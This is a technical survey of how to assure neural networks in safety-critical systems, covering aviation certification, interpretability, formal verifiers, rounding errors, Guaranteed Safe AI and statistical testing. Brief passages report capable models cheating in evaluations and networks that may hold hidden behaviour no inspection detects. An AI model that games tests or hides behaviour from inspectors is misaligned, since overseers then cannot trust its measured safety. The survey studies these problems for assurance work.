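Comments on EASA's proposed rules closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had not yet responded to them in September, and that a further proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The SAE and EUROCAE committee, which began work in 2019, had about 1,800 comments to address after the first ballot on its draft, according to its slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but the working group's page, *WG-114* (EUROCAE), now gives the end of December. AMLAS remains a reference outside aviation rules, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a framework for using AI in safety-critical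 work, cites it.

EASA, the SAE and EUROCAE committee, and York neither assign a $p_{nf}$ to a network that satisfies their guidance nor promise a failure rate for it. The developer has to derive performance targets from the safety assessment of the particular system and show that the network meets them. SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Their slides class a deployed model as either correct or incorrect, where "correct" means qualified for use, possibly with a list of known problems, rather than free of faults.

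The draft standard is also limited to networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and developers cannot use it for functions above level C, which is two levels below level A, the level for catastrophic failures. The committee presents the level C limit as a precaution because the technology is new. Even a network that satisfied every objective would not have passed scrutiny equivalent to the level A scrutiny that supports a high $p_{nf}$ for flight controls. The US report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) likewise finds uncertainty about how to certify such networks confidently.

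### Reverse-engineering small networks

Evidence about the training process does not establish what the network learned, because similar training can produce very different weights with similar performance. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to recover from the weights an algorithm that people can understand. If it succeeded completely, an assessor could review that algorithm much as an engineer reviews a conventional design.

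A common test case is a small network that adds two numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 7 makes 4. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that such a network represents numbers as angles and combines them using trigonometry. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that later researchers found two algorithms, nicknamed "clock" and "pizza", and that a setting in the network's design affects which one it learns. Both give the right answer, so testing the answers would not show which one a network had learned.

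Nanda's explanation was also incomplete, because it described the algorithm but not how one layer of the network carried out its part. Others had described that layer's behaviour by trying every possible input, which becomes impossible as the range of inputs grows. *Modular addition without black-boxes* explains the layer as estimating an integral, with each artificial neuron contributing something like the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and supports the explanation with a formal proof. Getting this far took several groups of researchers, even though the network's whole task can be written in one line of ordinary code.

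### Compact proofs

An explanation of a network can sound right and still miss cases in which the network does something else. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests an explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. The proof uses the worst case for any part of the network's behavior that the explanation doesn't cover, so a poor explanation leads to a low guaranteed accuracy or a long proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a test for explanations produced by any technique.

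Gross and colleagues trained a very simple transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to report the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. It had a single layer of attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a transformer gives each item in its input. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and the copies averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy over all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

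They examined one copy in detail and confirmed the pattern in the rest. Increasing a number in the input by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so most of the attention goes to the largest number. The network then copies whatever it is attending to. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about seven, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01 per cent of inputs.

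The simplest proof of accuracy is to run the network on every input. To shorten it, Gross and colleagues used the structure of the attention layer. They proved that if the network is right on certain simplified inputs, each containing at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied inputs built from the same numbers. The amount of checking then grows with the cube of the number of possible values. With still more of the explanation, they made the cost grow roughly with the square. The figures are averages over the 151 networks, with the number of arithmetic operations rounded to a power of two:

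| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | $2^{47}$, about 140 trillion |
| Check simplified inputs ("cubic") | 95.31% | $2^{25}$, about 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation ("sub-cubic") | 70.2% | $2^{21}$, about 2 million |
| Also approximate the attention pattern cheaply | 31.6% | $2^{21}$, about 2 million |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than trying every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. With shorter proofs, the guaranteed accuracy drops quickly, although the networks' actual accuracy is unchanged. These proofs replace parts of the calculation with approximations and have to allow for the largest possible errors. The guarantee can depend heavily on how well the proof limits these errors. One sub-cubic proof guarantees 63 per cent accuracy with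 a technique for limiting them, but only about 57 correct answers out of 16.8 million without it.

Gross and colleagues consider the accumulation of such errors a major obstacle. A network contains many small irregularities that follow no known pattern and mostly cancel out. Unless someone can explain why they cancel, a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination. When the researchers approximated several of the network's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why the errors stay small. Large models have far more layers through which errors can build up.

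For an assessor, the 95.31 per cent guarantee means that the pfd is at most about 0.047 if all inputs are equally likely. Given the proof, this limit is certain, but it is modest, since a run of 63 correct answers on randomly chosen inputs would give 95 per cent confidence in the same limit. The proof also doesn't support a claim that the network is fault-free, because it leaves open whether the network fails on the remaining inputs. A typical copy has an accuracy of 99.92 per cent, which means about 13,000 wrong answers, so its $p_{nf}$ for "always reports the largest number" is zero.

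A compact proof could show that a network is free of faults only by guaranteeing 100 per cent accuracy, which requires an explanation with no gaps that matter. The method would be better suited to a narrower claim, such as that the reported number is never more than one below the true maximum. Gross and colleagues say that their approach can handle any formally specified aspect of performance, though they proved only overall accuracy.

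### What researchers can explain in large models

A single neuron in a large language model typically responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to imitate part of the model using *features*, internal signals that each respond to something people can recognise, such as a bridge or a disease. Only a few features are active at a time. Analysts treat the active features as a description of what the model is doing, which works only if the imitation is accurate.

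Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether such descriptions remain stable when a request is reworded. In one of their examples, the strongest features for a request about culturing a pathogen were about pathogens, and a safety auditor reading them would have blocked the request. After a minor change using synonyms, the strongest features were about workplace culture, and the same auditor would have allowed it.

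They repeated the comparison on five small language models and measured how many of the 20 strongest features remained among the strongest after a change to the text. In the GPT-2 layer with the least overlap, one type of imitation kept eight or nine of the 20 when one word was replaced and about two when the text was completely paraphrased. The other type kept about 16 and 11. Some of this instability comes from the models themselves. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word for 21 per cent of the one-word substitutions, so an accurate description should sometimes change too.

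To separate the two causes, Ladner and Althoff measured the error of the imitation directly. For a set $\mathcal H$ of internal states that contains those produced by rewording a sentence, they looked for the smallest $\delta$ such that

$$\lVert \text{original}(h)-\text{imitation}(h)\rVert_\infty\le\delta\quad\text{for every } h\in\mathcal H.$$

The double bars with the infinity sign mean the largest difference in any single number. An automated verifier proved upper limits on $\delta$, and a search for bad cases gave lower limits. For GPT-2, both limits grew so much in the later layers that Ladner and Althoff doubt the features there mean much. Retraining one imitation with the verifier in mind reduced the proved upper limit by about 90 per cent. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proved to survive rewording.

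Ladner and Althoff say that, as far as they know, these are the first formal guarantees for mechanistic interpretability of large language models. The guarantees apply to one layer at a time and to inputs close to particular sentences, because the verifiers cannot yet handle a whole model. They also concern only the accuracy of the description, and a model with a perfectly accurate description could still behave dangerously.

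Researchers have no agreed measure of how much of a large model is understood, but Anthropic's researchers gave a rough indication in 2025. Their method of tracing computations through Claude 3.5 Haiku gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they said that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In related work, a model rebuilt from interpretable features chose the same next word as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. Unexplained computation is therefore normal in large models, whereas a DO-178C reviewer would treat a few untraceable lines of code as a problem to resolve before approval.

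### What inspection can add to the probability

The estimate of 0.8 to 0.9 for conventional software came from programs that had passed extreme scrutiny and then served for years. No comparable group of networks exists. EUROCAE has not published ED-324, so no network has a service record under the finished standard, and 29 independently developed networks would have to serve without a relevant failure to support a figure of 0.9. Those networks would also have been developed for level C functions and accepted with some errors, so their record would be better evidence that careful training makes failures rare than that it makes them impossible.

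Process evidence is still useful, because a network trained on poorly labelled data, or tested on images used in training, deserves less confidence than one developed properly. The assessor can also use the operational design domain to determine which future demands the evidence covers. But no published result converts compliance with learning assurance into a value of $p_{nf}$, so an assessor who assigns a value such as 0.9 on that basis is guessing.

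The value of examining the mechanism depends on how likely the examination is to find a serious fault if there is one. Call this probability $d$. If the examination finds nothing and would never raise a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives

$$p_{nf}^{\,new}=\frac{p_{nf}}{p_{nf}+(1-p_{nf})(1-d)}.$$

An assessor who starts with a $p_{nf}$ of 0.5 moves only to 0.53 if $d$ is 0.1, but to 0.91 if $d$ is 0.9. Moderate values of $d$ can be useful for bootstrapping. For example, an examination with a $d$ of 0.65 would raise $p_{nf}$ from 0.26 to 0.5. After one failure-free year, that would increase confidence that the next ten weeks will also be failure-free from 90 to 95 per cent.

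For the tiny networks, researchers can make $d$ equal to one by trying every input. For large networks, nobody has established a value of $d$ for the kind of fault that matters here. The quarter of prompts that Anthropic's researchers could explain is not an estimate of $d$, because a dangerous fault may lie in the computations they could not follow. In theory, a network can contain hidden behaviour that no feasible inspection would reveal.

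One could estimate $d$ by planting known faults in networks and counting how many the inspectors find. The estimate would be too optimistic if planted faults are easier to spot than those that arise in training. It would also stop applying if developers used the inspection to guide further training. Suppose they retrain a network each time an inspector sees a suspicious feature, and stop when no such features appear. They may have removed the fault, or they may have selected a network with a fault that this inspection cannot detect. To tell which had happened, an assessor would need an inspection method that the developers had not used.

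## Mathematical proof about trained networks

An inspector of a network has to estimate how many faults the inspection would miss. A mathematical proof avoids this problem for the claim it covers, because it applies to every input in a stated region. Gross and colleagues used explanations of how tiny networks worked to build such proofs. Programs called neural-network verifiers work without such explanations, treating the trained weights as a system of equations and searching for a violation of the claim.

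### How a verifier covers every input

Many of the networks that verifiers check use a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) encoded such a network as a list of constraints. For each neuron, one constraint sets its input to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and another sets its output to the larger of that sum and zero. The engineer then adds the limits of the input region and the opposite of the desired property. For example, to prove that a car's network never commands a negative braking force, the engineer adds the constraint that the force is negative. Any input in the region that satisfies all the constraints is a counterexample. If the verifier can show that no such input exists, the property holds throughout the region.

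The weighted sums are easy to handle because methods for solving linear constraints are old and fast. The neurons make the problem hard because each can be either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. Fixing the state of every neuron leaves only linear constraints, but a network with $n$ neurons has $2^n$ combinations of states, or about $10^{90}$ for 300 neurons.

Katz and colleagues illustrate their method with a network small enough to verify by hand. It has one input $x$, two hidden neurons and one output $y$:

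$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,-x),\qquad y=h_1-h_2.$$

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that $y$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.1 when $x$ lies between −1 and 1. The method that needs the least computation is to pass ranges through the network. Each hidden neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between −1 and 1. That range is correct, but the calculation doesn't track how $y$ depends on $x$. The ranges therefore don't rule out $y$ being −1 when $x$ is 1, a difference of 2.

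A better method encloses each neuron's output between two sloping lines, which keeps some of the connection:

$$\frac{x}{2}\le h_1\le\frac{x}{2}+\frac12,\qquad -\frac{x}{2}\le h_2\le-\frac{x}{2}+\frac12.$$

Subtracting $h_2$ from $h_1$ gives $x-\tfrac12\le y\le x+\tfrac12$. The difference is now at most 0.5, which is still too much.

The verifier therefore splits the problem into cases. If $x$ is zero or more, the upper neuron is on and the lower one is off, so $h_1=x$, $h_2=0$ and $y=x$. If $x$ is zero or less, $h_1=0$, $h_2=-x$ and again $y=x$. The difference is exactly zero in both cases, which proves the property. The neurons can be both on or both off only at $x=0$, so the two cases already cover those combinations.

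Modern verifiers repeat this on a large scale. They calculate bounds, stop if the bounds are good enough, and otherwise split the input region or a neuron and try again on each part. This method, called branch and bound, works because most neurons never need splitting. Within a small region, the bounds often show that a neuron is always on or always off.

A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it reports every true property as true. A program that only calculated bounds would be sound but incomplete, since it would fail on the example above. Soundness matters more for $p_{nf}$ because an unsound verifier can give an assessor confidence in a faulty network, whereas an incomplete one wastes some effort.

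### What the hardness result implies

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but all known algorithms for finding a counterexample, or ruling one out, become impractically slow on some large networks.

This is a statement about the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify, even if it is large. The annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) includes 100 networks that encode logic puzzles, using constructions adapted from Katz and colleagues' paper. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools solved all 100, including puzzles with dozens of variables.

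The difficulty also depends on how the weights implement a function. One of the competition's other test sets comes from a program that makes a network harder to verify without changing its behaviour. Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares two controllers that steer a simulated robot around an obstacle. A verifier called CORA took 412 seconds to prove that the ordinary controller was safe, but about two seconds for the one whose training allowed for uncertainty in the robot's position. An assessor who needs a proof should therefore tell the developers before training begins.

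### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

The best-studied case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers calculated the advice for a very large table of situations and trained neural networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. An early prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The possible advice is to do nothing, or to turn left or right, either weakly or strongly.

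Every input is a physical quantity, so engineers can write down exact properties for the network to satisfy. They cannot do this for a requirement like "detect every pedestrian". Katz and colleagues proved, for instance, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and is never "clear of conflict" when it is close and on a collision course. Earlier specialised tools could handle only a single layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

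Ten such properties became a standard test. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 cases to check. Some originally took days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per case. The properties hold in 139 cases and fail in 47.

Neither answer shows whether the aircraft will collide. A network that gives bad advice may correct it a second later, and one that always advises a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead may advise it too late. Determining whether they will collide requires analysing the *closed loop*, in which the advice changes the aircraft's path and the new position determines the next advice.

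Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from every possible near-collision, in which the aircraft have no vertical separation and are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. For each one, they calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier, and ran the network on those positions to check whether it would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this step to build chains of earlier positions. Any chain that reached back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, was a route from ordinary flight to a near-collision. They rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid so that the number of cases to run was finite.

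They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed advice instantly, and another aircraft that flew straight at constant speed. These assumptions favoured the system, but the proof still failed. As they refined the grid, they found collisions in the original system as well as the rounded one. They could prove the rounded system safe only by restricting the aircraft's own speed. The networks were an early prototype, so the result doesn't show whether later versions are safe. For that prototype, $p_{nf}$ for "never collides" was zero, even though verifiers had proved many of its narrower properties.

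A related system, VerticalCAS, gives advice about climbing and descending. Sasaki and colleagues used nine networks, each with 100 hidden neurons, and asked whether the aircraft stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. CORA proved that three of the eight cases it analysed were safe and found violations in the other five. Half the cases assumed that the pilot always chose the permitted acceleration that brought the two aircraft closer together, and only one of those was safe.

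### What verifiers can do in 2026

VNN-COMP gives the broadest picture of current verifiers. The organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost, and whoever proposes a set of problems chooses the time limit for each question in it. In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 main sets of problems, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 main sets, containing 3,373 questions. The table shows a selection of the tools:

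| Tool | Questions solved | Share | Incorrect answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (winner) | 3,164 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck (second) | 3,108 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT (third) | 2,679 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT (fourth) | 2,637 | 78.2% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46.0% | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 40.9% | 58 |
| Agate | 254 | 7.5% | 955 |

A property counts as "solved" whether it is proved or refuted. The winner proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that its author entered as a baseline, so simple methods can solve nearly half the questions.

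The largest network in the competition is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allow changes to a single pixel and others to every pixel. But the winner solved only 123 of 200 questions about two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, and the other 77 make up more than a third of all the questions it left unsolved in the competition. Transformers multiply internal values together and use more complicated functions than ReLU, so their bounds become loose quickly.

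A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. This could be a real advance, but the test set's designers had removed most images with counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the set may not expose unsound tools. Elsewhere in the competition, the organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers.

The error counts combine false proofs with failures to supply a valid counterexample, and only a false proof would inflate $p_{nf}$. Most of Agate's 955 errors appear to have come from a bug in the part that writes out counterexamples. But the organisers can usually detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, and an undetected false proof counts as correct. Two of the test sets make detection easier by using problems whose answers the designers know or in which they have hidden counterexamples. The winner's one penalty came from the set with hidden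 counterexamples.

### Sample inputs and the whole input space

Most of the competition's questions about images concern *local robustness*. The verifier takes one image, such as a photograph of a truck, and tries to prove that no change below a stated size alters the label the network gives it. This claim is well defined, and its $p_{nf}$ is high once a sound verifier has proved it, but it covers only images close to that photograph.

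Developers often report how many test images have both a correct label and such a proof. For one network in the 2026 competition, trained specifically for this on small colour photographs, the share is 66 per cent when each colour value may change by up to 2 steps out of 255, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 84 per cent. When the limit is 8 steps, the corresponding network has a share of 35 per cent and an accuracy of 57 per cent. The 66 and 35 per cent figures are useful estimates of how often a new photograph would get a correct and stable label.

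Even 10,000 successful proofs would leave nearly all possible images uncovered. A region that lets each of a photograph's 3,072 colour values change by up to 2 steps either way fills about one part in $10^{5{,}500}$ of the space of images. Most of that space is meaningless static, so this fraction exaggerates the gap. In practice, though, the next photograph from the camera will almost certainly lie outside every verified region.

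The ACAS Xu properties are stronger because they cover large parts of the input space, whether or not the training data contained examples there. A few of the competition's test sets go further and cover every state of a simple control system. One set has 12 networks, with between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters, that certify whether a controller keeps a system safe, where the system's state consists of two to six numbers. The winner proved six of the 12 properties and refuted the other six. This kind of verification can support a claim about all future demands if every demand falls within the stated limits, and it is practical mainly for small networks whose few inputs have a physical meaning.

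Other methods handle larger networks by proving cruder bounds. In Lipschitz certification, engineers calculate a number $L$ that limits how fast the gap between the network's two highest scores can change as the input changes. If the gap at a given image is larger than $L$ times the largest permitted change, no permitted change can alter the label. The check takes milliseconds, and researchers have applied it to networks with billions of parameters, but each check covers only the inputs near one image.

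### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Verifiers normally analyse a network as a function on real numbers, but the computer in the aircraft uses *floating-point* numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so it rounds after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Subtracting first gives 1. Parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

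In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that a verifier can be sound for the real-number network and still be wrong about the deployed one, which is a different mathematical object. They also constructed networks that behave differently in particular computing environments, and every verifier they tested failed to give correct bounds for the deployed versions. More precise arithmetic inside the verifier does not solve the problem unless the deployed network uses the same arithmetic.

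How much this matters depends on whether anyone is trying to exploit it. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for images that contradicted real-number certificates. For three ordinarily trained networks, he found none among the test images at the usual sizes of change. Contradictions appeared only for changes of about two millionths or less. When he altered the weights to magnify the rounding errors, the networks' accuracy barely changed, but up to 7.9 per cent of a network's certificates were false. An assessor can accept a small deployment doubt for weights from a trusted developer, but has less reason to do so for weights downloaded from a stranger.

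One response is to verify the program that will actually run. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example where this changes the answer. The function SoftSign never decreases as its input rises in real-number arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it decreases slightly just above an input of 15. However, when they ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, the tools were correct on an average of 11 per cent and incorrect on 3 per cent. About one definite answer in five was wrong, which is far too many for a safety argument.

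Murray calculates how far rounding can move the outputs and requires that much extra margin before issuing a certificate. A program called Rocq checked the proof that this method is sound. The method certifies whole test sets at a few milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, and the extra margin eliminates few certificates except on one of the image sets. The method assumes standard rounding rules, and the certifier is a separate Python program that nobody has formally verified.

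Other researchers try to remove the mismatch. Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point arithmetic, where engineers can put a firm limit on the rounding error. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) proposes hardware that would calculate with real numbers to whatever precision the answer requires. Bak and Tran's method could also help. It rounds the inputs to a grid, so engineers can run the network on every grid point. If they used the same hardware and order of operations as the aircraft, their check would include its rounding errors. This is feasible only for networks with a handful of inputs.

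File conversions can also make the verified network differ from the one in use. Developers typically train a network in one format, export it to a second and pass that version to the verifier, and each step can change the calculation. *TorchLean* (2026) uses a single definition of the network, written in Lean, for both running and verifying it. Lean is a language whose proofs a computer can check.

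The verifier is a program too, and may have bugs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certification methods, reports that when Tobler and colleagues formally verified a certifier, they found exploitable flaws in the widely used original program. In one demonstration, the original program certified a network as robust on 98.42 per cent of a set of handwritten digits, although an even larger share of the digits had counterexamples within the certified distance. The review also identifies a subtler error in some certifiers. They estimate $L$ by a process that approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the network look more robust than it is.

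An assessor could have a large verifier write out its proof, then check the proof with a much smaller program instead of trusting the verifier. Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the competition, which does not yet require it.

### Turning a proof into a value of $p_{nf}$

Suppose a verifier has proved that a controller never lets a mine truck come closer to the vehicle ahead than a stated formula allows. If the truck nevertheless has a serious fault, at least one of three things must have gone wrong. The specification may permit something dangerous, the verifier may have reported a false property as proved, or the deployed program may not compute the function that the verifier analysed. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a rule called the union bound. Therefore

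$$p_{nf}\ \ge\ 1-\left(d_{spec}+d_{ver}+d_{dep}\right),$$

where $d_{spec}$, $d_{ver}$ and $d_{dep}$ are the assessor's doubts about the specification, the verifier and the deployment. With illustrative values of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.02, $p_{nf}$ is at least 0.92. The rule does not require the doubts to be independent, and independence would hardly help, since it would raise the figure only to 0.9217.

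By Bishop and colleagues' table, a $p_{nf}$ of 0.92 is enough to turn one failure-free year into 95 per cent confidence in the next five, for a fleet of constant size. It also exceeds the 0.8 to 0.9 that the service record supports for heavily scrutinised conventional software, which is a reason to examine the inputs. The table below varies them:

| Case | Specification | Verifier | Deployment | $p_{nf}$ at least |
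|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative values | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Checked proof and sound treatment of rounding | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.948 |
| Better specification only | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Broad safety claim with a weaker specification | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.82 |

For a broad claim such as "causes no serious collision", the largest doubt is about the specification. Almost all the research on verifiers and rounding addresses the two smaller terms, and perfecting both would raise the illustrative figure only from 0.92 to 0.95. The 0.05 assigned to doubt about the specification is probably too low. Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX both had serious faults in their requirements, and it would have been wrong to treat the proved ACAS Xu properties as a specification of safety.

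The order of priority changes when the claim is narrow. If the claim is only that the braking command stays between zero and full braking, the specification is a single inequality that almost nobody could doubt. The deployment then deserves most attention, especially if the weights came from someone the assessor does not trust.

A verifier doubt of 0.01 looks reasonable for the best tools. The 2026 winner received one penalty in about 3,200 answers, though undetected false proofs could make its true error rate higher. nnenum and NeuralSAT received penalties on 3 or 4 per cent of their answers. An assessor could run two verifiers, but both may make the same mistakes. SuperSimple, for instance, uses the same bounding library as α,β-CROWN.

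The doubt about a verifier's proof, $d_{ver}$, depends on how many networks violate the property as well as on the verifier's error rate. Suppose that nine out of ten networks violate the property, and that a verifier reports a false proof for 1 per cent of those while proving the property for every network that satisfies it. Out of 1,000 networks, it will report correct proofs for 100 and false proofs for 9. About 8 per cent of its proofs are then false, so $d_{ver}$ should be 0.08, not 0.01. Developers can create this situation unintentionally by retraining a network repeatedly until the verifier approves it. Checking the written-out proof, or training networks that usually satisfy the property, would reduce the problem.

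### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed extending this approach to powerful AI systems in general. In their proposal, called Guaranteed Safe AI, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of an absolute statement.

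Bak and Tran's analysis is a small example of this approach. Their world model is a set of equations for two aircraft, and their specification is that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. Without the equations, they could only have proved properties of the network's advice and would have missed the collisions. This is the best argument for requiring a world model, as the programme does, because harm usually depends on what happens after the network produces its output.

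The main objection to the programme is that it is speculative, because nobody has a world model for most of what a general-purpose AI system does. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that the threats people worry about most involve systems too complex to model precisely, such as human bodies and societies, and that measuring their starting conditions would be impractical. Current results cover much simpler systems. The largest in Sasaki and colleagues' 2026 comparison are an aeroplane and a small drone, each with 12 state variables, which the tools analysed over two and five seconds of flight.

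Supporters can reply that AI will do much of the work, as it already does for proofs. Two researchers used Anthropic's Claude Code to build Vibecheck, the runner-up at VNN-COMP, in two months, and it received no penalties in the main competition. Murray also used AI to develop his computer-checked proofs, and checked the definitions and main statements himself. But both projects began with precise claims. Even if a computer confirms that a conclusion follows from a world model, proof alone cannot show that the world behaves like the model.

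Doubt about the world model therefore becomes a fourth term in the union bound, and it can be much larger than the others. In Bak and Tran's model the other aircraft never turns, though real aircraft often do. A designer can reduce the doubt by allowing more behaviour in the model, but then fewer safety properties are true. If the model of a road lets other drivers do anything physically possible, no controller can satisfy "never has a collision", because another driver can always ram the car. Someone has to decide which behaviour to exclude and justify that choice with evidence about how people drive.

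## Statistical testing before deployment

A verifier cannot check that a car's network detects every pedestrian, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Testers do not need that definition, because a person can look at each test image and decide whether the network was right. Testing can therefore address broad claims that cannot be proved, but it covers only a sample of possible inputs, so it mainly provides evidence about how often a system fails.

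### What makes a test valid

Testers often pick the inputs they think are most likely to cause failures. This is a good way to find faults, but the share of these inputs on which the system fails is not an estimate of the pfd. To estimate the pfd, engineers need an *operational test*, in which they draw demands at random from the operational profile. If one landing in ten will take place at dusk, about one in ten of the runway network's test images should show dusk.

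Existing datasets often don't reflect how common each kind of input is in use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) points out that developers normally collect balanced data, so that the network performs well even on categories that are rare in use. Engineers can correct for this by giving some images more weight, but only if they know the proportions in use. The profile of use also includes how people run the system. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that raising the usual caps on computing in tests of AI agents changes their measured capability, so a test with a tight cap poorly represents use without one.

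Someone also has to judge each response correctly. If the judge misses half the failures at random, the true probability of failure on demand could be twice what the results suggest. A judge who always overlooks the same kind of failure is a worse problem, because more testing with that judge will never reveal those failures. Judging is also harder when capable models pass a test in a way its designers did not intend. AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability.

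Finally, the demands must be reasonably independent of one another and new to the network, like the test set that AMLAS keeps from developers.

### What a clean test shows

The usual 95 per cent upper bound on the pfd is the value of $q$ at which a clean test of $n$ independent demands would have had only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

$$(1-q)^n=0.05,\qquad q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

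The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets for language models typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while the models in service process billions a day. The table applies the rule to tests of various sizes:

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the pfd | Failures per billion queries at that pfd |
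|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |

The last column gives roughly the highest number of failures that is still plausible after the test. It is not a prediction, and the true number may be zero.

Often only some of the trials in a test are relevant to a particular fault. In 10,000 images, the car's network made no error that would have kept the car from braking for a person. But if only 2,000 of those images had a person in the car's path, the upper bound on the chance of missing a person is 3 in 2,000, five times as high as 3 in 10,000.

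A single relevant failure proves that the network has a fault, but testers can still bound the pfd. With one failure in $n$ trials the bound is about $4.7/n$, and with two it is about $6.3/n$.

Carmakers rely on bounds of this kind because they do not expect perception to be perfect. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the methods behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour. They consider a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within a metre. They say that no current perception system can meet this requirement with certainty and that intensive testing will always find violations, which means that $p_{nf}$ is zero for this requirement.

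They also reject the plan of building a car first and then driving it until its failure rate is known, which would take a large fleet many years. They call this the "Approval Trap" and propose testing the parts separately. In their example, a camera, a lidar and a radar look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss no pedestrians, one and two respectively. Starting from a flat prior, Werling and colleagues estimate their failure probabilities as $p_1=1/1002$, $p_2=2/1002$ and $p_3=3/1002$. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

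$$p_1p_2+p_1p_3+p_2p_3-2p_1p_2p_3\approx1.1\times10^{-5}.$$

To reach the same estimate by testing only the complete car, they would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many.

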